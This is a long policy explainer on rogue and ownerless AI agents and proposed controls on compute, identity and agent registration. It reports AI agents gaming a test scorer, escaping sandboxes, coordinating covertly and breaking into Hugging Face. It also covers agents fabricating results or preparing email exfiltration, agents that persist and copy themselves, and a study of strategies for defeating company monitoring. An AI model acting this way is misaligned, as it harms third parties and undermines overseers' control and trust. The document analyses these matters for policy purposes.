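# Rogue AI as a justification for central control of computing power, identity and AI deployment

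## Rogue agents, ownerless agents and the controls proposed against them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, accounts or other software. It may browse websites, write and run code, or pay for services. It runs on a model, which is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, that developers set through training. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file. Running them takes compute, meaning time on specialised chips that a user owns or rents from a cloud provider. Every hour of compute costs money, so somebody has to pay to keep an agent working.

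That somebody is usually the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Courts do not treat software as a legal actor, as Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, and they attribute harm to developers, deployers or operators. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability suit proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. An agent that nobody runs or answers for would leave a court without a defendant. Some writers on AI policy therefore want agents to carry identifiers, and want providers to know who rents large amounts of compute. Their critics fear that these measures would let a few authorities or companies control who may use computers, and for what.

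### Two separate properties

"Rogue" has no settled meaning. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures the real issues. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* includes the complaint that talk of an AI system's motives shifts responsibility away from the people who build and deploy it. Rowan Howard-Jones, a researcher quoted in the same column, roughly defines a rogue agent as one that acts outside the bounds of its task, a definition that doesn't depend on motives. For example, if she asks an agent for her bank balance but forgets to give it her login details, it should not hack the bank.

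Here, a rogue agent is one that acts against the wishes of the people who built or run it. This definition compares what the agent did with what people wanted from it, and leaves open whether the agent has intentions.

An ownerless agent, which some authors call "self-sovereign", runs on resources that no identifiable person or organisation controls or answers for. Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that "self-sovereign" and "rogue" are related but not synonymous, and four cases support this distinction.

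| Case | Rogue? | Ownerless? | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face | Yes | No | OpenAI, on whose machines they ran |
| A lawful agent that pays its own running costs | No | Yes, if nobody keeps control of it | Nobody |
| A criminal's agent whose owner hides | No, it does what its owner wants | In effect, until investigators find the owner | The criminal, once found |
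| An agent that keeps running after its principal dies | Not at first, though its behaviour may drift | Yes, unless an heir takes it over | Nobody, or the heir |

An ordinary office assistant is neither rogue nor ownerless. Arguments for strict control rely mostly on agents that are both, which are missing from the table because there is no documented example.

An agent can break the law whether or not it is rogue or ownerless. A criminal's agent does so by following its instructions exactly. Qu and colleagues also describe how an agent given an innocent instruction to earn money might slide into fraud because fraud pays better. Whether that agent counts as rogue depends on how much its developer cared how it earned the money.

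### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, comes from two accounts published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI released *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with a longer technical report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, released *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to prepare it.

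OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent must exploit a given flaw and bring back a hidden string as proof. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and disabled some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some had no solution.

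From 8 July, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart left messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They also used flaws in the service to reach the open internet. METR counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this makeshift message board by 13 July. It also counts about 700 agents that joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. These agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained credentials and some private data.

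The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They had worked out the hidden strings within hours, but they wrongly assumed in their written reasoning that OpenAI's scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The attack grew out of an effort to learn how the scorer worked. The agents also wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task. One paused over this, then resumed after another agent posted "GO". A few declined to take part.

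OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's account, although METR reports that no unexplained redaction affected its conclusions. The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July and had so many transcripts that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

The agents were rogue, since no human had asked for any of this, but they had an owner throughout. Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that the weights stayed on OpenAI's compute, that the agents did not copy them out or try to get replacement compute, and that as a last resort someone could have unplugged the machines. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI began to stop the runs and quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible.

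For eleven days, OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not know that it should. One of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June, staff who traced suspicious traffic to an ExploitGym run advised that the run did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. The company also concedes that monitoring it already used on other work would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

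Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face only on 20 July. A victim can thus be unable to tell who owns the agents, even though the owner exists and could switch them off. The same thing happened in the autumn, when an informal group of researchers called Swarmchasers found a fleet of agents trying to get around the anti-bot protections of a Chinese map service. The agents were apparently trying to learn which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use. Mint reports that Tencent, whose cloud platform hosted the agents, later confirmed that they came from evaluations of other companies' models.

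Other recorded incidents can also be traced to an operator. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which a large developer's agents defied what their users wanted, escaped a test environment or fabricated results. In August the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. The Eurasia Review op-ed *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* says the institute ended those runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. On 18 November OpenAI described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

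In the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the July events a significant loss of control. The Eurasia Review op-ed places the incidents it discusses near the bottom of a scale that ends with a system no one can bring back under control. Both descriptions are defensible, since OpenAI lost control of its agents and then regained it, but neither describes an ownerless agent.

### What a self-sovereign agent would need

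Qu and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, set out what full independence would take. Their self-sovereign agent has four properties:

- **Operational independence:** it performs tasks without real-time human oversight.
- **Resource autonomy:** it acquires and spends enough money or compute to keep itself running without a fixed human sponsor.
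- **Persistence:** it can move, copy or restart itself across different providers' machines, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools as conditions change.

They arrange the path to this state in four levels. A Level 1 agent depends on a sponsor's accounts and money, and ends when the sponsor withdraws them. An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its costs:

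$$E[R] \geq C_{inf} + C_{tool} + C_{cloud} + C_{tx} + C_{retry}$$

The terms on the right are the costs of running the model, of outside tools, of servers and storage, of payment fees, and of failed attempts. A self-funding agent at this level is still easy to stop, because it lives on one host, and the host can close the account whatever the agent's balance. Level 3 removes that weakness through copying. A lineage of copies survives when new ones start faster than others can shut them down:

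$$\lambda_{spawn} > \lambda_{takedown}$$

Level 4 adds the ability to revise strategies and code well enough to keep going when platforms change their rules.

Agents have already shown operational independence, as when the July agents worked for days without human direction. Those agents also showed some adaptive capability by devising new techniques and sharing them. But Qu and colleagues regard reliable self-modification over long periods as an open problem, because an agent that rewrites its own memory or strategy often damages what worked before.

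There is little evidence on resource autonomy. A chatbot called Truth Terminal manages a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. The agents of Spore.fun, an experiment that began in 2024, hold wallets and issue tokens to fund themselves. Qu and colleagues find that most such systems depend on a single source of income, usually the sale of meme coins. They also cite one developer's report that more than 2,000 machine-written blog posts earned about $200 in a week, and a benchmark of freelance work on which the best agents completed 2.5% of projects. The benchmark figure dates from 2025, so it is a poor guide to what newer models could earn.

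Agents have persisted against someone trying to shut them down only in simplified experiments. An investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, describes a study in which Anthropic researchers built a network of eight virtual Android devices and made them easy to break into. In four of five trials a model spread to all eight, and in the fifth it reached seven. The larger model that did the spreading ran elsewhere and installed a smaller model on the devices, so the trials did not show a model copying itself unaided.

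In April 2026 Qu and colleagues acknowledged that no fully self-sovereign agent existed, but called one a near-term possibility. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* goes further. It notes that the July agents earned nothing, held no funds and bought no compute, but argues that every missing piece is already on sale, so closing the gap requires procurement and not research. This gives too little attention to the first inequality, that an agent must earn more than it spends. Anyone can buy an agent a wallet and a server, but nobody has shown that the agent would then cover its expenses month after month.

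Profit also affects who would answer for such agents. Qu and colleagues expect early versions to share a wallet with their developer, or to pay the developer part of their surplus, because developers want a return. A court could pursue the developer of such an agent. Ball reports in Hyperdimensional that he has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release self-sovereign agents and keep no financial stake in them.

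### Agents that outlive their principals

An agent could also lose its owner by accident. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) consider agents that run on a blockchain, a ledger and computing platform that thousands of independent machines maintain and no operator can switch off. Such an agent can hold its own money, and special hardware can seal its keys so that even its deployer cannot extract them. The owner may then die, lose their own keys, or belong to an online collective whose members drift away, and the blockchain would not record the change.

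The agent goes on trading and paying its bills. It halts only when its money runs out, and anyone can revive it, even decades later, by sending more. Nobody monitors or corrects it, and the market it trades in rewards whatever behaviour keeps it solvent. Hu and Fangting call such agents "feral", by analogy with domestic animals that have returned to the wild and no longer have an owner who answers for the harm they do.

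Their work is speculative design. It centres on a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a designated heir. It documents no real agent that has outlived its owner. The scenario ends with an agent hiring people to pass identity checks on its behalf, which gives it an owner who exists only on paper.

On an ordinary cloud account, an agent would probably not run for long after its owner's death, since the provider stops the machines once payments from the owner's card fail. The incidents reported up to late November 2026 also include no case of an agent continuing to run after its owner's control ended. This is weak evidence that no such agents exist, because loosely organised volunteers have found some of the known fleets and Swarmchasers expect that more remain undiscovered.

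### Registration, licensing and monitoring

The proposed controls fall into three groups. Registration would require each agent to carry an identifier that an authority records and links to a responsible party. Licensing would require official permission to buy, rent or use compute above a threshold. Under monitoring, providers, platforms or governments would watch online activity for signs of agents that no one is responsible for.

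Each family of controls changes a term in the inequalities above. Registration lowers what an unidentified agent can earn, because law-abiding customers and platforms turn it away. Licensing slows copies from obtaining new machines, and monitoring helps others shut them down faster. Qu and colleagues doubt that any of this can prevent self-sovereign agents altogether, since copies can spread across providers and countries. They write that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence". But by their own condition, a lineage shrinks once takedowns outpace new copies, so an imperfect control can still be worth having.

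A control is central when one authority, or a few firms acting on its orders, can decide for everyone whether they may run an agent, rent chips or open an account, and those it refuses have nowhere else to go. A single compulsory identifier that every service must check before dealing with anyone is central in this sense, but a bank's fraud screening of its own customers is not. People can support identification without wanting central control. Ball would bar anonymous customers from large-scale computing and make agents traceable, but in Hyperdimensional he defends anonymous speech, opposes a ban on self-sovereign agents and doubts that the US government could lead the effort.

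Still, these measures tend to centralise control. They work best at a chokepoint, a resource that an activity requires and that few parties supply, and an agent can use any gap that one provider or country leaves open. An authority strong enough to cut off every ownerless agent could also cut off a company, a newspaper or a political opponent. Governments that built such an authority to contain misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might replace that danger with a small group that decides for everyone else and that nobody can check or remove.

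## The argument from ownerless agents to central control

The case for an authority that can cut off every ownerless agent has five premises:

1. Ownerless agents will exist.
2. They could do great harm.
3. Liability cannot deter an agent that has no owner.
4. Ownerless agents depend on compute, money and accounts that somebody supplies.
5. Controls on that supply work only if they cover every supplier.

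The conclusion is that governments must put suppliers and users under mandatory central rules.

The strongest version of the argument starts from the limits of punishment. Fines and prison deter people because they have money and freedom to lose. A court cannot jail an ownerless agent and may be unable to seize its funds. But the agent stops when its machines stop, so withholding compute works on any agent, whatever its goals. A single provider that did not check its customers could host all the agents that others turned away, so the rules would have to bind every provider.

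Public versions of the argument often skip steps. The NDTV opinion piece *Rogue Agents No Longer A Theory. World Must Regulate Agentic AI Now* (2026) starts with a swarm of OpenAI's agents that made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language programmers' wiki, and used it to swap tips on cheating at tasks. It then goes straight to urgent regulation and legal liability. But OpenAI built those agents and, by the same account, knew about the episode for weeks, so the episode is not evidence about agents that nobody is responsible for.

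Others do separate the two dangers. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) covers a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The paper focuses more on agents that never stop than on agents that go rogue on a task. On 30 September, a US Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president told the senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do.

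### Whether ownerless agents will arrive

Ball makes the strongest claim about whether ownerless agents will appear. In Hyperdimensional he calls them inevitable and argues that no regulation will prevent them, not even a ban on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run. Developers already want most of the necessary traits, he reasons, because customers value agents that can work unaided for a long time. A capable agent with a long-term objective may also find it useful to hold on to compute, money, passwords and spare copies, since losing them would make the objective harder to achieve. It need not be conscious to do this. A developer might train such tendencies out of its own models, but nobody can make every AI company do so. Some people have also told Ball that they will release ownerless agents, either as performance art or because they believe that mere computation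 cannot be dangerous.

Deliberate release is the strongest of these reasons, because it takes only one determined person and does not require a misaligned agent. The others explain why an agent might try to survive on its own, but not how it would earn enough money to keep running. A reader commenting on Ball's essay objects to the talk of inevitability, because people at AI companies are describing as fate something they could choose to stop. This objection is fair for models still in development, but weaker for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

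Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates four things that people call "rogue AI". Agents have already done two of them, breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of their test environments. He considers the other two, full escape and infiltrating an organisation from within, hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". He worries that people who treat all four as the same will overreact to some dangers and underreact to others.

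If Ball is right, the first premise is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. Rules that cannot prevent ownerless agents can be justified only by how far they reduce the number of agents or the damage. Ball thinks a full ban might increase the damage by shutting lawful ownerless agents out of legitimate work and pushing them towards crime, much as he thinks the War on Drugs worsened the drug trade. He also finds it plausible that people should want more open-weight models, for self-defence.

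The comparison with drugs is weak because drug prohibition created a black market when many buyers had no legal substitute, whereas a customer who is forbidden to hire an ownerless agent can hire an ordinary one. A ban might therefore deprive the public of few services. But it would remove any reason for an ownerless agent to behave lawfully, which is Ball's main concern. He would instead give agents lasting identifiers, so that businesses could refuse to deal with criminal agents and authorities could freeze their assets, while other agents traded openly. The claim that ownerless agents are inevitable is a weaker objection to this proposal than to a ban, since identifiers can do some good even if many agents don't have them.

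### How long agents can hold out

An ownerless agent that someone can find and stop within a day is a small problem. The fullest evidence on how long agents can avoid being found and stopped comes from inside AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored them. METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

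METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or make one withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down.

When the agents could easily check their progress, they finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they did much worse when a task needed strategic judgement, stealth or a sense of what an opponent would do. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by an organisation that covers AI risk, gives an example. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model, and wrote down 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for defeating the company's monitoring. Anthropic's best internal models did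 little better than chance at telling them apart. The researcher estimated that Anthropic would catch a badly misaligned agent within a few days, or at most a few weeks.

The evidence on motive is also mixed. 80,000 Hours traces most of the danger to the pursuit of ordinary tasks, because developers train agents to finish what they start, and an agent that runs short of compute may take more than it should. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely cheated or overstepped their limits, but outside artificial scenarios it knew of none that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. An agent that takes compute to finish a task has no obvious reason to keep paying for compute afterward.

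These findings bear on ownerless agents only indirectly. A rogue deployment inside a company runs on the company's machines, so it has an owner. The company can read its own logs and bills and turn off its own hardware, and no investigator on the open internet can see as much. On the other hand, the company pays for the electricity and the chips, while an agent outside would have to pay for them itself. METR's assessment therefore provides a good deal of evidence about whether an agent can hide, but almost none about whether it could earn enough to keep running.

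METR stands by its conclusions but discloses the limits of the exercise. Participation was voluntary, companies could redact their private information, and a company could withdraw silently before approving the use of that information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

Time is a larger problem, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The break-in at Hugging Face in July fits the spring finding, since OpenAI was slow to notice its agents but able to stop them. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The spring finding is therefore best read as a record of early 2026 and a weak guide to what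 agents could do a year later.

### How much harm they could do

Ball sees only one natural limit on the number of ownerless agents, the cost of compute. Suppose that a model's weights fill 5 terabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips holds 640 gigabytes, so the model needs at least eight servers, or 64 chips. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the servers cost $128 an hour, or about $1.1 million a year. The same servers can run many copies of an agent, which spreads the cost, and a smaller model needs far less hardware. Even so, an agent running on a large model would need the income of a small business or would have to share the cost with others.

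There is little sign of that income. 80,000 Hours describes trials in which Claude Opus 4.7 was told to make as much money as possible with $5,000 and four days of internet access. It made nothing in any of four runs. The company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco, where it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Four days is a short time to start a business, and both examples are from the first half of 2026, so they show what agents could not do at that time.

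Ball expects competition between agents to push the price of online piecework down to subsistence, and guesses in Hyperdimensional that many ownerless agents will therefore commit or assist crimes, which might pay better. He calls the eventual size of this labour market "deeply unclear", and thinks there could be a handful of agents or an enormous population.

Ownerless agents may well remain no more than a nuisance. Sourbut points out that cybercrime already costs the world trillions of dollars a year and that societies largely manage it. A population of agents large enough to do great damage would also be harder to hide than a small one, because each extra copy needs more chips, makes more payments and contacts more services. A small population could still survive for a long time, as small criminal groups do.

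Special rules for ownerless agents also need to address the harm those agents would add to what people already do with their own agents. That added harm is smaller than the total danger from AI agents. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists incidents from 2026 that no human directed, but notes that attacks directed by people are much more common. If a criminal's agent and an ownerless agent can do the same damage, stopping only ownerless agents leaves most of the problem in place.

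Some critics suspect the warnings themselves. Ball anticipates readers who will dismiss his essay as "science-fiction hype" that AI companies spread to shut down open-weight rivals, capture their regulators and raise their own valuations. A company's interest in a warning is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, makes a more useful criticism that holds even if the threat is real. It argues that the current fear of AI hacks and rogue agents would lead officials to write any mandate too broadly, and so to treat routine security work as suspicious.

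On the harm premise, the best reply from supporters of strict control is that a self-copying population is easier to prevent than to remove, so waiting for proof of great harm could mean waiting too long. The strength of this reply depends on how fast such a population could grow, and the evidence on income suggests that in 2026 it could hardly have grown at all.

### Where liability stops working

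ITWeb puts the premise about liability plainly: a self-funding, self-copying agent "leaves no operator to sanction", and no regulation in force addresses it.

So far, though, reported incidents have been traced to companies. Those that Tribune Online lists include Claude and Gemini models that reached the systems of real organisations during evaluations, an OpenAI agent that accessed an Australian government Medicare statistics portal, and an Anthropic model that sent a false homicide tip to the police in Philadelphia. Each model has a known developer. The legal difficulty in such cases is that the developer, the infrastructure provider, the business that deployed the agent and its user might all bear some blame. Legislators can settle that by assigning responsibility, without controlling who may rent computing power. *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International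 Studies (Mehta, 2026), likewise argues that the Hugging Face incident exposed flaws in the security practices of AI developers and in the regulation of AI.

Even if an agent has no owner, somebody trained the model, and somebody released the agent or failed to contain it. If the missing pieces only have to be bought, as ITWeb argues, somebody with signing authority has to approve each purchase. Liability can make these people more careful, even though it cannot deter the agent.

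Liability works badly in some cases. A person who releases an agent anonymously may never face a court. A small developer may have no money to pay for the damage, and a foreign one may be out of reach. When an agent's owner has died, there may be no wrongdoer. The developer of an open-weight model may be easy to find but have only a remote connection to what a stranger's agent later did.

The other premises also weaken this one. If every ownerless agent needs compute and accounts that somebody supplies, the supplier is always at least one identifiable party. A court could hold a cloud provider responsible for continuing to host an agent after someone had reported it. Courts would apply that rule case by case, after the fact, and the provider would not have to investigate every customer in advance. The rule would fail against a provider in a country whose courts did not cooperate, so even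 this narrower rule would have gaps in coverage.

### Compute, money and accounts

The best supported of the five premises is that ownerless agents depend on suppliers, though the three resources are not equally easy to control. Compute requires physical machines, which have a location and an owner. A platform can close an account. Money is harder to block because, according to ITWeb, nobody can switch off a cryptographic wallet at the protocol level. An authority can put pressure on businesses that accept the money or exchange it for ordinary currency, but the balance remains in the wallet.

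An agent also doesn't have to buy the compute it depends on. The July agents used machines that other people were paying for. Rules on the sale and rental of chips don't stop an agent from breaking into computers, and better security helps more there than a licence. Stolen compute is less dependable for the agent than a paid account, however, because the owner of a hijacked machine has good reason to want it back.

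### Whether every supplier must be covered

The argument leads to central control mainly because of its fifth premise, that controls fail unless they are complete. This premise extends the rules from cloud companies to every seller and user. If controls worked reasonably well despite gaps, governments could regulate a few large providers and leave everyone else alone.

The claim has some merit. The Cato Institute, which opposes broad customer checks, agrees with their strictest advocates that bad actors will evade partial ones. It expects honest firms to disclose what they are doing and others to spread their work across providers or run open-weight models on their own hardware. Cato concludes that the checks would "filter for candor, more so than criminality". It sees this as a reason not to impose broad checks, but someone who accepts the harm premise could argue for extending them instead.

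Regulators already face pressure to extend such rules. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule under which suppliers may have to find out about their customers' customers. Worries about Chinese access to advanced computing prompted the rule.

How much coverage a control needs depends on what it is for. Suppose that a control blocks a share $c$ of all attempts to start new copies of an agent. The lineage then shrinks when

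$$(1-c)\,\lambda_{spawn} < \lambda_{takedown}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad c > 1-\frac{\lambda_{takedown}}{\lambda_{spawn}}$$

If copies would start twice as fast as they are shut down without the control, blocking just over half of the attempts is enough to make their number fall. If they would start ten times as fast, the control has to block more than 90%. Doubling the speed of takedowns in that second case lowers the figure to 80%, so faster takedowns can make up for blocking fewer attempts. In this simple model, the control has to block every attempt only as takedowns approach zero.

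The model leaves out displacement. A copy refused by one provider may try another, so a control that covers most providers may still block few copies. But the remaining providers have a limited number of chips, which caps the population of ownerless agents, and they can raise prices as demand grows. A control that covered 95% of the world's compute would leave these agents competing with other customers for the remaining 5%.

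Partial coverage can therefore keep the number of ownerless agents low, but it cannot guarantee that there are none. Such a guarantee is needed only if a few surviving copies could cause a catastrophe. That is a much stronger claim than saying that ownerless agents could do great harm. It resembles the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable-world argument, in which some technologies let a very small number of actors cause a catastrophe. Nothing in the 2026 incidents shows that a few ownerless agents could do this. Agents with expert knowledge of biological weapons might come closer, but the danger would then come from the knowledge and the materials, and a human with an ordinary agent would pose it too.

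The demand for complete coverage also weakens the argument, because no government can achieve it alone. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that AI debates in many middle powers and emerging economies are mostly about dependency, market concentration and geopolitical subordination, and that rogue agents have not been central. Countries with those priorities have little reason to join a strict system designed by the United States or China. If a single gap defeats the controls, strict national rules would impose burdens and still fail. Advocates who reply that national rules would help anyway have given up the premise that every supplier must be covered.

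### What survives if a premise fails

The argument also assumes that no narrower measure would be enough and that central rules would do less harm than the agents they stop, though neither assumption is on the list. The Cato Institute includes the first among the conditions for customer checks in general, and complains that nobody has rigorously tested alternatives such as heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger security. Cato still accepts checks in some settings, such as when a developer gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems.

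If ownerless agents arrive but do no more damage than ordinary cybercriminals, the case for licensing users fails, because societies do not license every computer owner to stop cybercrime. More modest measures would still be justified. Agents that do business could carry identifiers, hosts could have a duty to act on credible reports, and police could be funded to pursue agents that these measures miss.

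If instead the harm could be great but grows with the number of agents, obligations could fall on the largest providers and purchases, where most of the capacity is, and not on small providers or individuals. Ball's ban on anonymous large-scale computing fits this approach because it limits anonymity for one kind of customer without requiring an authority to approve every user.

The argument justifies full central control only if a few agents could cause a catastrophe and any supplier outside the rules could host them. Someone who accepts both claims has a serious case for compulsion by treaty, and national rules would be at most a first step towards one.

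The case for wider controls would be stronger, well before any catastrophe, if an agent covered its own costs for months without help or if a deployment survived a determined attempt to shut it down. The $5,000 trials are a crude test of the first, and longer trials would cost little. METR could look for the second when it repeats its assessment, tentatively in late 2026. Governments can prepare in the meantime. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that the United States is nowhere near having the identity infrastructure he proposes, so anyone who wants it ready in time has to start early. But designing and testing such a system commits a government to much less than making it compulsory for everyone.

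## Registering AI agents

According to Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the agents on sale in mid-2025 stopped before every purchase so that their users could type in a name and a card number, which told the seller whom to bill. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, expects developers to stop requiring the user's involvement as agents sign contracts, set prices and hire people for days at a time. A supplier with an unpaid invoice would then have to find out who sent the agent.

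Company law already solves a similar problem. A US state requires a company that does business there to file its name and the address of someone who will accept legal papers. A customer with a complaint can look up the entry and sue without tracing the shareholders. Hadfield wants a similar public record for agents, and notes that the United States has no registration rules specific to AI. China registers algorithms and chatbots as products, but such an entry does not show whose instructions a particular agent was following. The European Union first drafted its AI Act on the model of product safety law, so the Act is also organized around systems and their uses.

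### From issue to revocation

The most detailed design comes from Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), who report on a workshop held in August by Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Suppose that a florist uses an agent to buy stock from wholesalers. With the cryptography and some details filled in from common practice, the design would work like this:

1. **Issue.** The florist registers her agent with a third-party registry, which checks who she is and issues an identifier. The agent holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. The registry records a matching public key, which lets anyone check the signatures.
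2. **Link to a principal.** The registry records that the florist answers for the agent. Like a number plate, the identifier means little to a passer-by but leads back to a person. It is also "pairwise", which in identity systems means that each wholesaler sees a different identifier, so two wholesalers cannot combine their records of her purchases.
3. **Record permissions.** A profile lists the underlying model, the tests it has undergone, the company that provides the agent, the principal, and what the agent may do. The florist might allow it to spend €500 a week on flowers.
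4. **Present.** The agent sends its identifier to a wholesaler's website. The site replies with a random number, the agent signs it, and the site checks the signature against the public key. For a small order the site could skip all this, and for a large one it could ask the registry for parts of the profile.
5. **Delegate.** The agent starts a sub-agent to compare delivery prices, and gives it a signed statement of what it may do. The sub-agent's permissions cannot exceed the agent's own, and the wholesaler can follow the signatures back to the florist.
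6. **Revoke.** If the agent misbehaves, the florist or the registry marks the identifier as invalid. Sites that check its status then turn away the agent and any sub-agent that got its authority from it.

Delegating to software is harder than delegating to employees because an agent can copy itself. Ten copies that each inherit a €500 limit can spend €5,000 unless somebody counts the total. The florist's bank could do that for payments from her account, but nobody is as well placed to count the emails her agents send or the promises they make. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to track the ancestry of agents that split, copy themselves or merge, and to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. A separate entry for every short-lived copy would be pointless, so a workable registry would probably list the florist's main agent and rely on signed delegations for the copies.

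### What an identifier proves

Identification is a claim about which agent this is, and authentication is proof of that claim. Authorisation is permission for a particular act. Attribution establishes, usually afterwards, who is responsible for what an agent did. A scheme can do one of these well and fail at the others.

Web software already identifies itself in a line of text called the User-Agent header, but the sender can write anything there. National Law Review reports that Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over how Perplexity's agent identified itself in this header while collecting data from Amazon's systems. A cryptographic signature would have let Amazon check the agent's identity.

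Authentication does not show that an agent is doing what it should. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's, so correct identifiers would have shown only where they came from.

The agents also wouldn't have had to show identifiers, because intruders who exploit a software flaw can bypass the login page. Hadfield and colleagues use the break-in to explain why agents need identifiers, but these would have helped Hugging Face only if the agents had used them during the attack, or if something outside the agents' control had attached them to the traffic. Registration is better suited to agents that have to ask a service for what they want.

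With a correct registry entry, a court knows where to send legal papers, but legislators still have to decide who pays for harm the agent causes. Hadfield leaves open whether the user or the developer of the underlying model should be strictly liable (liable without proof of fault).

### Who would have to register, and who would have to check

The idea of identifiers for AI systems predates the incidents of 2026. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed attaching them to individual instances of a system, such as a single chat session. Someone dealing with an instance could look up its safety certificates or find out whom to contact if it malfunctioned. Chan and colleagues relied largely on demand from the parties involved to drive adoption, and thought identifiers were most warranted where a system moves money or contacts real people.

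Hadfield's own proposal would require agents by law to register, and anyone who transacts with an agent to verify its registration. In 2023 she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly suggested the same method for the most advanced AI models. Commercial buyers would face penalties for not checking a model's registration, as employers do for not checking that a recruit may legally work. The state would have far less policing to do because every buyer would do some of it. Revoking a registration would also work as an "off-switch", since an agent that nobody may deal with has no economic value.

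The workshop design does not require businesses to check an agent's identity. They may ignore it, confirm only that an identifier exists, or ask for more. The design needs no new law or government body, and registries would store sensitive data with a neutral third party, which would release it only through legal process. These are advantages for privacy, but an ownerless agent could use any service that chose not to check.

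Hadfield raises another objection to a purely private system in a footnote to her own paper. Private schemes, she writes, can manage relations only between their members and the parties to a transaction. If an agent crashes the website of someone who never joined a scheme, a private registry may have no duty to respond to that person. She concludes that such claims by outsiders require public registration.

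Ball's design differs mainly in letting ownerless agents register in a separate class. Hadfield also thinks there is a reasonable chance that agents will eventually have to become legal persons, able to own property, sue and be sued. A registry would then record the agent's own assets and obligations. She says such agents would need assets or insurance to pay claims against them.

| Scheme | Who registers | Who has to check | What happens to an ownerless agent |
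|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers for instances | Those who deploy AI systems, if they choose | Nobody, though a business may insist | Some businesses may refuse it |
| Public registry with a duty to check | Every agent that takes part in the market | Those who transact with agents | Loses lawful business, unless it can register as a legal person |
| Workshop design | Agents whose principals choose to register them | Nobody | Can use any service that does not check |
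| Ball's design | Agents, with a separate class for ownerless ones | Large compute providers, for their customers | Can register and trade openly |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody | Federal agencies and contractors, on their own networks | An organisation that finds it can cut it off |

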